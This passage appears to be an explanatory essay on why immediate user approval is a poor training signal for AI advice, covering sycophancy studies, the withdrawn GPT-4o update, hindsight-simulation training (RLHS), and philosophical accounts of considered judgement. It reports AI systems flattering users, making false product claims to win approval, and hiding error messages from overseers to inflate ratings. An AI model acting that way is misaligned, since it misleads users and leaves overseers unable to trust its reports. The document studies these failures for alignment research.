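Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to rated conversations on average. This was true whether the potential disempowerment involved beliefs, value judgements or actions, and across subject areas.

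In a few conversations, the classifier also detected signs that the harm had occurred. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

Regretted actions received low ratings partly because of how the researchers identified them. They looked for remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", which some users made after sending a message the assistant had written for them. A user who has just typed that is unlikely to press thumbs-up, whereas one who now believes in a conspiracy doesn't know anything has gone wrong. Thumbs ratings therefore seem to reflect this kind of harm once the user has noticed it, and users who notice later may never return to the conversation to rate it.

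The high ratings for risky conversations are harder to interpret because only some users rate conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. A person who asks for a ready-made message and gets one has a good reason to be pleased, and the message may do no harm. Sharma and colleagues accept that their findings could reflect users' lasting wish to defer to the assistant, as well as a weakness of short-term ratings.

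The researchers also tested whether a reward model shared users' preference for disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. In this method, called best-of-N sampling, a larger N selects more strongly for replies that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but using it to select replies did not make disempowering ones much more or less common. The reward model did not show the strong preference for these replies that users' raw thumbs ratings might suggest, but it did little to reduce them.

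### The GPT-4o update

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how relying on immediate approval to both train and test a model can contribute to sycophancy. OpenAI says its main reward signal had limited sycophancy until the use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, weakened that signal's influence. The company still considers these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it found that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

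Before the launch, OpenAI gave the updated model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies and patterns of use with those for the old model. The users seemed to like the update. The company's automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

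The user test was unlikely to catch the problem because it also measured approval. If training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had made the model more flattering, the flattery would have looked like an improvement in the test results.

The release began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It had been watching user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend, so users' reactions may have helped to expose the problem as well as to create it.

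OpenAI reports no second round of ratings from the users who had liked the update, so the account does not show that they changed their minds, and the later verdict was the company's own. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which would still be a measure of satisfaction, though taken later.

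### Flattering advice and its effects

Experiments can show what flattering replies do to people because researchers randomly assign who receives them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that, on average, 11 AI models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of cases when tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

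The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point.

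They also liked the flattering chatbot more. In a preprint with the same title that covers two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. People were equally likely to call the flattering chatbot and the other one objective or fair.

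The researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared praise with condemnation, and some of the difference may come from people whom the critical chatbot persuaded that they were wrong, rather than from flattery. People also reported only their intentions, straight after the chat. Nobody checked whether they later apologised, or whether an apology would have been right, since the experiment deliberately used conflicts in which the fault was unclear.

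*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison and followed people for longer. The researchers recruited 1,400 American adults and analysed data from 1,364. They assigned each person to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one that offered several perspectives, a challenging one, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, including career decisions. The researchers chose situations where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because uncritical support could do real harm.

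After each conversation, people who used the affirming chatbot rated it higher than people who used the neutral one. They felt more understood, found the conversation more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions.

The benefits did not extend to the rest of their lives. Compared with the neutral group, they felt no better understood by other people and were no more open to being wrong. They spent about as much time with others but were slightly less satisfied with those encounters (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, and were almost as inclined to turn to it as to friends and family.

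The fall in social satisfaction was small, and the researchers had preregistered that measure as exploratory. Only one of their four main measures, whom people would turn to for advice, showed a statistically significant difference between the affirming and neutral groups. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. This result is some reason to doubt that flattery alone explains all the effects Cheng and colleagues found.

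People who enjoyed the affirming chats and felt a little less satisfied with their friends might have rated the chats just as highly a year later. Collecting the same ratings again would not have revealed the effect on their friendships, because the ratings didn't cover friendships, so the researchers had to ask a different question to find it.

### Advice that people follow

If ratings are unreliable, a developer might instead measure whether people follow the advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues tested whether following it benefits them in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). They had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies.

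About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also made some suggestions. People followed advice about careers less often than advice about health (64.8% against 73.0%). They followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice, and 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe did what the chatbot suggested.

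Yet the advice did not improve their well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Discussing a problem lowered their well-being for a while, but by the follow-up the groups did not differ. Measuring mood immediately would have made the advice look worse than it turned out to be, and counting how many people followed it would have made it look better.

The trial suggests that a company should not count advice as successful just because users took it, but it cannot show that the advice was useless. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so there is no comparison with people who did nothing or asked a friend. A general measure of well-being may also miss the benefit of a better-written job application, and three weeks is too short to judge a change of career.

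### When liking and benefit agree

People's first impressions of AI responses can be sound, so the evidence does not show that people tend to like what is bad for them. In the BITE study, accuracy ratings changed over two days in only 23 of the 71 pairs. People can also spot some bad advice immediately. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the effects of personalised language models, cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly.

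The clearest example of a feature that people responded to and later benefited from is personalisation, in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. For half of the participants who discussed a problem, the chatbot could see personal details and their answers to questions about the problem. They followed its advice slightly more often than the other half (77.7% against 73.6%) and reported higher well-being at the follow-up. This finding links acting on advice with later benefit, but it does not show that the people who liked their conversation most were the ones who gained.

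Some evidence on loneliness is also encouraging. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites studies in which people felt less lonely after using AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, over the course of a week, as a reason not to assume that repeated use is harmful. People could feel less lonely after each conversation without becoming less lonely in general, but *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which companions improved long-term well-being for people who already had a moderate social network. It also cites work linking heavy reliance on companions to withdrawal and dependence, so the outcome may depend on what else a person has in their life.

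Immediate ratings can also differ from later outcomes in education. Denton and colleagues report that AI can support learning over time when its designers build in the right kind of help, but can harm it when students use AI without that help. A student who wants a finished essay and a student who wants to learn to write might both press thumbs-up for a well-written draft, though only the first got what they wanted. The review also describes a year-long study of cancer specialists using an AI tool, whose productivity rose at first while their expertise gradually declined. A specialist could have accurately rated how much work the tool saved and still not noticed the decline in their expertise.

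### Three explanations of a gap

A person's later rating can differ from their first for at least three reasons, which call for different responses. Faulty memory and random variation can also make the two ratings differ, but neither means that the person has learned anything or wants something different.

The simplest reason a later judgement can differ from an immediate rating is missing information. The estate agent rated the description of the workplace policy without knowing that the policy no longer existed. She wanted a correct description both then and later. People who think a flattering chatbot is objective also lack a fact, in their case about the chatbot. The later judgement is then better by the person's own original standard, and a developer could try to supply the missing fact before asking for a rating, by waiting for the outcome or simulating it.

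The explanation from short-sighted wants is that someone may also know everything relevant and still give too much weight to how they feel now, like the gym member in the earlier example who goes home without exercising. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

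That choice doesn't show that anyone was short-sighted, though it might look like choosing comfort over good advice, because wanting to be understood is a good reason to have a conversation. It would be short-sighted if the same people, thinking calmly about the week ahead, would have asked for a chatbot that challenged them. In that case, giving them more facts would not help much, but letting them choose in advance how the assistant should treat them might.

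The third possibility is that the person's standards changed between the two judgements. Ibrahim and colleagues found signs of this. People with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on average, while for those with the affirming chatbot the difference was only 0.13. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction with their social lives. Their friends had presumably not become worse at listening. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot led people to expect more from everyone else.

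Judgements of a chatbot can shift in the same way. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. They may have come to want different things from the new chatbot, or they may have learned what it could do, in which case their earlier judgements were missing information.

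If a person has really changed between the immediate rating and the later one, both ratings may be right. The developer then has to decide whether to use the person's earlier or later standard, which is especially awkward if the AI system helped cause the change.

A trial could separate these explanations. Suppose the user with the secure job rated the reply that encouraged them to leave highly on Sunday evening, but rated it poorly three months later, after six weeks without pay. If they had lacked information, similar users who read a realistic account of those six weeks before rating the reply should rate it lower on Sunday too. If their wants were short-sighted, they would have preferred the drier reply if asked the Friday before, and they might prefer the encouraging one again after another bad weekend. If they had changed, they would also judge familiar cases differently, such as a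 friend's resignation years ago, even though they had always known its consequences.

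## Judgements made after the outcome is known

Waiting three months for a second rating is too slow for most training. A developer can collect something like a hindsight judgement within minutes by having a model simulate the outcome first. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on this idea, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

They object to immediate ratings because the rater has to predict where the advice will lead, and the advice influences that prediction. If an assistant tells the user with the secure job that employers are desperate for people like them, resigning looks safer, so the advice to resign looks better. Training on that rating rewards the assistant for raising expectations, whether or not they are realistic.

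### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues imagine a user who talks to an AI system until time $k$ and then acts for another $N$ steps. The user's utility is how well those later steps go:

$$U = \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^{k+1} r_{k+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k+N} r_{k+N}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$. The reward depends on the state of the world, $s_t$, on what the user does, and on the user's preferences, $\theta^H$, which the system does not know at first. The sum starts when the conversation ends, so it excludes any benefit the user got from feeling understood during the conversation.

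When the conversation ends, the user can only estimate $U$. The foresight value is their estimate:

$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim b_k^H(\cdot \mid z_k^H)}\big[EU(s_k, z_k^H; \theta^H)\big]$$

The user's state of mind after the conversation is $z_k^H$, and $b_k^H$ gives the probabilities they now assign to the different ways the world might be. $EU$ is the utility to expect if the world is in state $s_k$ and a person with that state of mind acts in it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. The hindsight value has the same form but takes its probabilities from somewhere else:

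$$\overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z_k^W)}\big[EU(s_k, z_k^H; \theta^H)\big]$$

$P^W$ gives the probabilities according to a world model, which predicts what happens next using the information $z_k^W$. Developers can keep the conversation out of $z_k^W$, so the assistant's claims cannot affect it. The user's state of mind still appears inside $EU$, because beliefs affect what people do, but it no longer affects the prediction of what their actions will lead to.

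Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. Liang and colleagues score buying nothing as 0 and buying a television without the required feature as −1. Buying the cheapest suitable television scores 1, and buying a more expensive suitable one scores less. A chatbot falsely says that the cheapest television has 8K, and the shopper, now 95% sure, buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, while the hindsight value is −1 if the world model has the specifications. If the chatbot had honestly said that none was suitable, the shopper would have left and both values would be 0. Training therefore favours the false claim if it uses foresight values and the honest answer if it uses hindsight values.

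### Training on simulated outcomes

To collect training data, Liang and colleagues had a simulated customer talk to the chatbots of two online shops. The customer knew what feature they needed but not which products had it. After each conversation, the customer bought one of three products or nothing, then learned whether the purchase had the feature. They said which shop had served them better only after learning this. For comparison, the researchers also trained chatbots on preferences the customer gave before learning the outcome.

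Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, supplied these training labels instead of humans. It played the customer, simulated the outcome and stated the preference. The team collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses. They then trained two smaller Llama models on this data, both with a reward model and with a method that learns directly from the comparisons.

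In one shopping experiment, a chatbot that learned from immediate feedback learned to please customers while selling them the wrong things. Its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating fell to 0.41 and utility rose to 0.18.

To check whether the simulated customer judged as people do, the researchers gave each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small test, since a model that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match all ten about one time in nine.

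### What real shoppers said

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to try the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

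| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company using them to compare the chatbots would have had no reason to prefer the one that served customers much better. Once people knew the outcome, the ratings differed by more than a point. This is clearer evidence of why ratings change than the BITE study could provide, because the researchers controlled what buyers learned between the two ratings.

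Liang and colleagues call the second rating long-term satisfaction, but half the participants finished the whole session in under five minutes. Before giving that rating, participants had only learned, within minutes, whether one purchase met one stated requirement. The researchers had assigned the requirement, so participants did not have to work out what they wanted. Nobody used the product over time.

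A follow-up by the same team, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined the trained chatbots' false claims more closely. Before training on immediate feedback, one model described a product as having the desired feature in 20.9% of cases where it had no information about the feature, and in 11.8% of cases where its information ruled the feature out. After training, these figures rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had stopped reporting the facts faithfully but had mostly not become confused about them. That is encouraging for hindsight simulation, since a model that misleads customers may still be able to predict outcomes accurately. But the result comes from the same group and models, so it is not an independent replication.

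Other recent methods use "hindsight" in a narrower sense. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses it to mean knowing the user's next message. Training this way on about 14,000 real conversations slightly improved one model's results on all the standard tests used, including one of following instructions. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) uses the term for the observed result of an AI agent's action. Unlike RLHS, these methods learn from what really happened, but a user's next message cannot show how their life went over the following year.

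### Good decisions that end badly

Judging decisions by their results is unreliable, because a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On average, the students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew the odds in both cases, so they learned nothing from the outcome about whether the physician had chosen well.

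Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The decision to operate scored 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even the few participants who said outcomes should not count rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

A reward model is partly protected from this bias because it scores a reply without knowing the outcome. If it learned to predict ratings like these, its score for the decision to operate would approach the average over many patients, about 1.69 (0.92 × 1.78 + 0.08 × 0.68). Luck would add noise to the training data but would not make a good decision look bad overall.

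Averaging works less well with comparisons. Suppose that, compared with saving up first, resigning at once turns out slightly better for 90% of users and ruins the other 10%. If evaluators always prefer the reply that led to the better outcome, the advice to resign wins 90% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores it about 2.2 points higher, however severe the ruin is. A developer who wants to use hindsight to train a model to be cautious would need ratings that record how bad an outcome was, on a scale wide enough to include disasters.

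Baron and Hershey also accept that outcomes are sometimes good evidence about a decision. Outcomes can reveal what the decision-maker knew, especially when decision-makers have a reason to deceive the people judging them. This applies well to the shopping chatbot, which had product details the customer lacked and was rewarded in training for making a good impression. An assistant giving career advice has less hidden information, and luck has more effect on how a career goes, so outcome bias is a stronger objection there.

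Hindsight bias is a separate mistake that makes an outcome seem to have been more predictable than it was. Baron and Hershey describe 1975 experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in which people who knew how a story ended estimated the probability that others would have given to that ending without knowing it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities given by people who didn't know the ending. An evaluator who reads that the user ran out of money may likewise decide that any sensible assistant would have predicted it.

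Asking the evaluator to rate the result instead of the advice would avoid that question. Showing several possible futures for the same reply might also help. Unlike a real user looking back, who has seen only one outcome, the evaluator would see that things could have gone differently.

People may also defend their choices. Someone who resigned may tell themselves it was for the best because the alternative is painful to admit. The shoppers showed little sign of this, since their average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell from 3.74 to 2.65 once they knew the outcome. But they had spent only five minutes and could return the product. Someone who gave up a career ten years ago has much more to defend, and may be satisfied because the decision changed what they care about. An outside evaluator reading a simulated outcome has no choice to defend, but knows less about what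 mattered to the user.

### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator does not have to be very accurate. Its errors do not depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by encouraging false hopes. They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the much smaller model they were training. It simulated outcomes less accurately, but the customers' average utility was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

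This argument covers errors that the assistant could otherwise exploit, but not errors that are always in the same direction. If a simulator overestimates how quickly people find work, it will rate advice to resign too highly in thousands of training examples, and averaging will not remove the error. Predicting whether a television has 8K resolution is also far easier than predicting a career, since the answer is in the product details.

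Tests of simulated people give mixed results even for short interactions:

- In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model playing buyers predicted real people's responses with 61.6% accuracy, and did better than 50% for about four in five users.
- *TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulated user with five AI researchers who were correcting a coding assistant. When a researcher had made a correction, the simulator identified the preference behind it about 67% of the time.
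- *Augur* (2026) tested whether adding a simulation of people's reactions over time helped language models judge 50 decisions. Overall, it did not reach the improvement that the researchers had set in advance as their threshold. It helped most on cases where the description of the decision gave the model little to go on.

The third result offers some hope for hard cases, but a simulation that helps a model classify a decision may still wrongly predict what happens to a particular person. People also value the same outcome differently, and Liang and colleagues leave simulations that fit individual users to future work. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) presents one approach, which writes a description of a user, simulates a conversation from it, compares this with the user's real conversation, and revises the description where the two differ. This could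 make a simulated user talk more like the real one, but how someone talks may reveal little about how they would cope with six months of unemployment.

Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, raise the more basic objection that feedback based on outcomes can teach an AI system to follow plans its overseers do not understand, because the plans lead to results that look good. They show that this can happen even when the outcomes come from a simulation with a fixed model, since the system can learn to influence that model. In RLHS, the simulated customer also decides after reading the chatbot's words, so a capable chatbot might learn to steer the customer.

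Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer an overseer's approval given in advance for future systems much more capable than people. They admit that MONA cannot eliminate sycophancy, and they do not recommend it for current systems. With today's advice chatbots, the more pressing risk seems to be that a flattering reply misleads people, and feedback given in hindsight addresses that risk more directly. Using real outcomes instead of simulated ones would avoid the simulator's errors, but the developer would then have to work out which of many replies over several months had caused each outcome.

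### Outcomes that stay hidden

Even a perfect simulation helps only if the evaluator sees the information that matters. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and would have found that it met the requirement, without learning that they had overpaid by $180. In this version of the method, customers learned nothing about products they had not bought, so a chatbot could gain by not mentioning them.

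Decisions about jobs have the same problem on a larger scale, because people who leave a job never see the life they would have had if they had stayed. Unlike real hindsight, a simulator could generate both lives for comparison, but the evaluator couldn't check whether it was accurate about the life that never happened.

Sometimes people cannot even see what the AI system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of an agent that installs software while a human judges its work from a log. The agent can hide error messages. The researchers assume that the human rates the value they expect, given what they can see:

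$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Here $s$ is the actual sequence of events, $O(s)$ is the part the human sees, $B$ is the probability they give to each possible sequence $s'$, and $G$ is the true return of a sequence. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and not attempting it is worth 0. If the agent fails and the error appears in the log, the human rates the work at −5. If the agent hides the error, the human sees an empty log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent never tried. The human therefore rates the work at −1, the expected value, so training favours hiding the error.

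Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent gets a better rating by making people overestimate its work. The opposite problem is overjustification, where the agent gives up too much to prove that it did well. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next. They prove that if training favors a suboptimal agent over an optimal one, the favored agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

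An alternative to showing people more is to model what they believe and correct for their mistakes, much as Marklund and Van Roy do with mistaken expectations about the future. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows about this mistake can still infer from the feedback that people want the robot to grasp the ball, and can reward grasping instead of hovering.

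Lang and colleagues tried taking the human's beliefs into account in four small simulated cases where standard training had led to the wrong behaviour. This led to the best behaviour in three of them, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the feedback was not enough to determine what the human wanted. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the human's ratings reveal only an average value for the two settings. More feedback of the same kind would not separate their values.

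These simulations also gave the learning system the human's exact beliefs, which a developer would not have. Lang and Forré make the approach somewhat more realistic by assuming that people think about a few important features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, instead of every possible sequence of events. They suggest using large AI models to represent people's beliefs. Their work is theoretical and does not test this on real people.

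For career advice, a belief model would need to include how easy a rater thought it was to find work. If that could be measured, it would help when there is no trustworthy outcome to show. Such cases could become more common if AI systems start reporting the results of their own work. Lang and colleagues imagine an assistant that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them the savings are growing. A hindsight judgement based on that report would be no better than an immediate one.

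### Simulating the year after resigning

Suppose a developer used hindsight simulation for the user with the secure job. A simulated user reads either the encouraging reply or the drier one and decides what to do. A world model then generates several versions of the following year, and an evaluator reads these before rating both replies. If the encouraging reply invented a shortage of skilled workers, users who believed it would run out of money in many of these versions, and the reply would lose its advantage. The drier reply might do better because its question about savings led some users to wait. The evaluator wouldn't need to know much about the job market to reach either result.

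The developer also has to decide when the simulation should stop. The user might be out of work after two months, in a worse job after a year and much happier after five, so the stopping point could change which reply looks best. In theory, the error from stopping early shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^{N+1}$ as the number of simulated steps $N$ grows. With monthly steps and γ = 0.99, a one-year simulation still leaves about 88% of the total weight on what happens afterwards, if the future has no fixed end. A thirty-year simulation would leave only about 3%, but there is no reason to trust a model's account of someone's life that far ahead.

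The evaluator would also be reading about those years instead of living them. The people who read about Jen's life gave almost the same rating to thirty happy years as to sixty, and an evaluator might overlook six months of worry in the same way. Even knowing how the year went, the evaluator would still have to decide how much security the user should give up for more interesting work.

The user could make that judgement themselves if they saw the simulated futures first. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) similarly proposes that people working with AI agents preview the likely results of several plans before choosing one. The user might notice that losing touch with their colleagues worried them in every version, though neither reply had mentioned it. But their prediction would then depend on the simulation, and an assistant that chose which futures to show could raise false hopes as effectively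 as one that praised the job market.

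## Judgements made after reflection

The user with the secure job could make a considered judgement before resigning, without waiting a year or reading a simulation of that year. Such a judgement requires adequate information and reflection, but what counts as adequate is less clear, because reflection can improve on a first reaction in several ways.

### What reflection adds

Compared with a quick thumbs-up, a considered judgement usually involves more time, more information, a check against the person's other judgements and a question about the long run. In ordinary life these tend to come together, but any of them can occur alone:

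- The user rereads the encouraging reply every evening for a week but learns nothing new. They have had only more time.
- A colleague mentions that the office is closing in March, and the user changes their rating in two seconds. They have gained only information.
- The user remembers telling their brother never to resign without six months' savings, and realises that they have less than that themselves. They knew both facts already, but had not compared them.
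- A pop-up asks which reply will help more over the next five years, and the user answers immediately. Only the question has changed.

A developer has to decide whether raters lack time to reflect or information about the user. Even with an hour for each comparison, InstructGPT's contractors would not have known how much money the writer of the prompt had in the bank.

### Rawls and reflective equilibrium

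The philosopher John Rawls popularised the term "considered judgement" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He set aside judgements about justice that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The first two exclusions would also suit ratings of AI advice, but the third would rule out almost every user, since people mostly ask for advice about things that affect them.

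Considered judgements can still conflict, and Rawls's method for dealing with this is reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as working back and forth between judgements about particular cases and the principles that people think govern them, either of which can change. Suppose the user believes that nobody should give up a secure income while a family depends on it, but admires their mother for leaving a bank to train as a teacher when the user was small. They might decide that the principle was too strict, and that leaving is acceptable if the family has savings and has agreed to it. When they apply the new principle to their own case, they realise that they have not asked their partner.

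*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person looks for a small set of principles that fits their considered judgements, much as a grammar describes how someone speaks. In the wide version, they also consider rival moral views and the arguments for them. Someone who applies a prejudice consistently might keep it under the narrow version, but the wide version would at least expose them to the arguments against it.

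Training a reward model, like reflective equilibrium, involves finding a pattern behind many judgements. But reflective equilibrium requires people to consider which of two conflicting judgements they would withdraw. Nobody asks raters to do this when their ratings conflict, and training fits the model to a compromise between the two.

Rawls did not assume that anyone would ever finish this process, or that there was only one equilibrium. If the user had first thought of an uncle who lost his house after resigning, they might have kept the strict principle and decided that their mother had been lucky. The same person, reflecting honestly on the same facts, could reach a different answer depending on which case came to mind first.

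### The fully informed adviser

Some philosophers go further and define what is good for a person by what they would want with full information. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed version of them, who reasoned without error, would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids.

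Railton's adviser considers what would be good for the actual person, whose needs may differ from the adviser's own. An adviser who knew everything would not need a bookkeeping course, but might want that person to take one before starting a business.

These accounts are attractive because they explain how someone can be wrong about their own good without judging them by anyone else's values. A user who likes a reply because it falsely claims there is a shortage of skilled workers is mistaken by the standard of what they would want if they knew the truth.

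David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubted that anyone could be such an adviser. Their arguments differ in detail, but a combined version runs roughly like this:

1. On a full-information account, one life is better for a person than another exactly when their fully informed adviser would prefer it for them.
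2. To compare the lives properly, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside, which no description can fully convey.
3. What a life is like depends partly on the temperament, concerns and ignorance of the person living it.
4. Some possible lives require incompatible traits or experiences. Sobel's example is an Amish person who does not know what the rest of society has to offer. An adviser who remembers the rest of society can't also experience that life as this person does.
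5. So no single adviser can fully know every possible life at once.
6. The adviser could try the lives one after another, but the earlier ones would affect how the later ones felt, and no order is the correct one.
7. So there may be no single answer to which life the adviser would prefer.

Sobel considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end. But it is hard to imagine what it would be like to hold all those conflicting memories at once, or to see why anyone should trust the resulting preferences. Rosati questions the adviser's authority, because someone whose personality had changed enough to appreciate every life might no longer share the concerns that made their advice relevant to the original person. Sobel also suggested that such an adviser might see an ordinary life as most people see life after severe brain damage, and wish their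 actual self dead.

One reply is that most decisions need less than the second premise requires. The user is choosing between two or three futures, and can talk to people who have lived something like each of them. Another reply is to accept the conclusion. If two lives cannot be ranked, as may be true of becoming a nurse or a violinist, then a theory that doesn't rank them is not mistaken.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament. A computer would simulate several versions of the person, starting from different times in their life and developing along different paths, and these versions would vote and trade with one another. The effects of order would show up as disagreement between members. Someone would still have to choose the members and the voting rule, and those choices could decide the result.

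*Against Utilitarianism*, a forum discussion of Sobel's paper, also questions why reflection should have this authority. People read a thermometer in good light because there is a temperature to get right. But if a person's good consists in what they would want after reflection, there is no separate fact for reflection to reveal, so its special status needs some other defence. One possible defence is that most people already give it that status, since they ask for the facts before big decisions and regret choices they made in ignorance.

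These objections count more against a definition of a person's good than against collecting considered judgements. A developer only needs a judgement that is better evidence than a thumbs-up, not a perfect adviser. The order in which people see facts still matters, because any interface that helps them reflect has to show some facts before others.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies a similar idea to a future AI system far more powerful than people. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. What Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI system should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished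 we were", and had grown up further together.

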